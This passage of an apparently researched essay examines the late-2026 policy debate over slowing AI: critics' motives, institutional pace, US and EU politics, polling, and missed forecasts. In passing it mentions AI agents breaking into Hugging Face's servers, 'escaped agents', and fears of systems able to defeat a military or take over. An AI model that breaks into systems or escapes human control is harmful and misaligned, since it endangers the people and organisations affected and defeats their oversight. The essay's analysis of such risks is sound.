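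Sacks and Huang suspect that the companies really want to escape existing liability. Huang said they were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." OpenAI is asking courts to rule that it is not liable for violence by ChatGPT users. But Amodei's November outline would leave liability law as it is. Sacks also doubts that METR is independent, saying it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. The outline would allow embedded evaluators to be government employees, which would largely address that concern.

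The investor Michael Burry offers two other explanations. Either progress has slowed and the companies need an excuse, or they want to raise their valuations before going public. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up counts against the first. The second could well be true of some executives, but Hinton, Bengio and the hundreds of academics who signed the October appeal would gain little from a higher Anthropic share price.

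The people who play down the danger have interests too. Hinton told NDTV that Nvidia's Jensen Huang "wants to sell more chips," according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. The interests on both sides are a reason to check their claims.

### Can institutions keep the pace slow?

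In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan concede more about the technology than most critics do. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. But they argue that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. Redwood Research's comparison of different kinds of software tasks supports this second claim.

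Slow adoption of AI by institutions is less reassuring about harm. A hospital may need ten years to adopt AI, but a criminal can use AI to attack it before then. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen to use the agents that broke into its servers. If organizations do change slowly, they will also be slow to improve their defenses, and attackers will have the advantage in the meantime.

The three authors partly answer this by urging institutional reform and calling society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Better security and faster repairs would help against criminals as well as escaped agents, so they meet Narayanan and Kapoor's test that a measure be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Someone who shares Christiano's fears would want them too, but would not expect them to stop a system that could defeat a military.

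### Trump, Congress and Europe

Trump rejected calls for more regulation in the days after Amodei's September essay. He said existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI, called the fears a "hoax," and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." His main reason was competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, WINS," he posted. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force," modeled on the Space Force, and a new AI czar, without naming anyone or giving a date. Ten days later he signed the voluntary accord with the companies.

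Hinton compared self-regulation to letting tobacco companies design the warnings on their packets. In 聯合新聞網's *川普把AI改名「超級智慧」 辛頓：證明他對AI幾乎一無所知*, he also argues that safety doesn't have to be a race, because countries can only gain by sharing ways of making AI benevolent when none of them wants it to get out of control anywhere. That may be true, but a country might still worry that sharing safety methods would help its rival build better AI.

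Congress, including members of the president's own party, is moving in a different direction from him. Before the midterms, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a company to throttle or shut down an AI product.

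Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) relays a Reuters report on their plans for January. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models, and the party plans rules on when AI companies are liable for harm. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause. He called a pause in frontier development the "absolute minimum." He won a competitive state with this platform, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

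Sacks expects any such agency to become a censor. He argues that regulators who can hold up a model until its developer answers their "notes" will soon have notes about misinformation and dissenting opinions. In August he had also predicted that models would wait in a queue like the one at a motor vehicle office while China caught up. Delay is a fair concern, since a review lasting years would use up an American lead that ChinaTalk puts at six or seven months. A law could reduce the danger of censorship by listing the permitted grounds for blocking a model and letting courts review each decision. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no published grounds, and Sacks defended it the next day.

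European leaders have been friendlier to Hinton but have not adopted his timetable. He addressed the heads of the EU's 27 governments in Dublin on 13 November. The EU still maintains, as Virkkunen said in October, that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

### What the public thinks

Americans were worried about AI well before the incidents of 2026. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The concerned share rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, while ChatGPT spread and the first appeals appeared. It changed little between then and the June 2025 survey.

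Most Americans also prefer safety rules to speed when asked to choose between them. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Including data security in the first option makes it more attractive, because someone who cares only about privacy would choose it too.

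The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in the autumn of 2025. About 64 percent thought that nobody should ever develop it, or that nobody should do so until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute was campaigning for that policy of waiting for proof of safety at the time, so the result deserves more caution than Gallup's. But AP-NORC, which has no such campaign, published a poll in October 2026 titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

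The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were far more concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction, and those worries are reason enough to want AI to slow down. The polls therefore don't show that most people expect extinction, and politicians who cite them as support for a treaty on superintelligence are reading too much into them.

### Have missed dates hurt the people who warn?

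In late 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 AI safety researchers and advocates, including Hinton and Bengio, for *MIT Technology Review*. Most had slightly lengthened their timelines over the previous year but were as worried about the eventual danger as before. Some thought that colleagues who had given very early dates could damage the whole field's credibility if those dates passed uneventfully.

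Opponents cite forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Huang told Klein that the forecasters' "track record is horrible," and gave radiology as his main example. The AI 2027 group's revised forecast also led to headlines about a postponed apocalypse.

A loss of credibility is much harder to find among people who were not already opponents. Public concern in Pew's surveys held steady from 2023 to 2025, while several well-known predictions failed. More heads of AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026 than had signed the pause letter in 2023, and Republicans joined Democrats in drafting bills to block unsafe models. The incidents of that summer probably contributed more to this support than any forecast did, and they may have hidden a loss of credibility that would have been visible in a quieter year.
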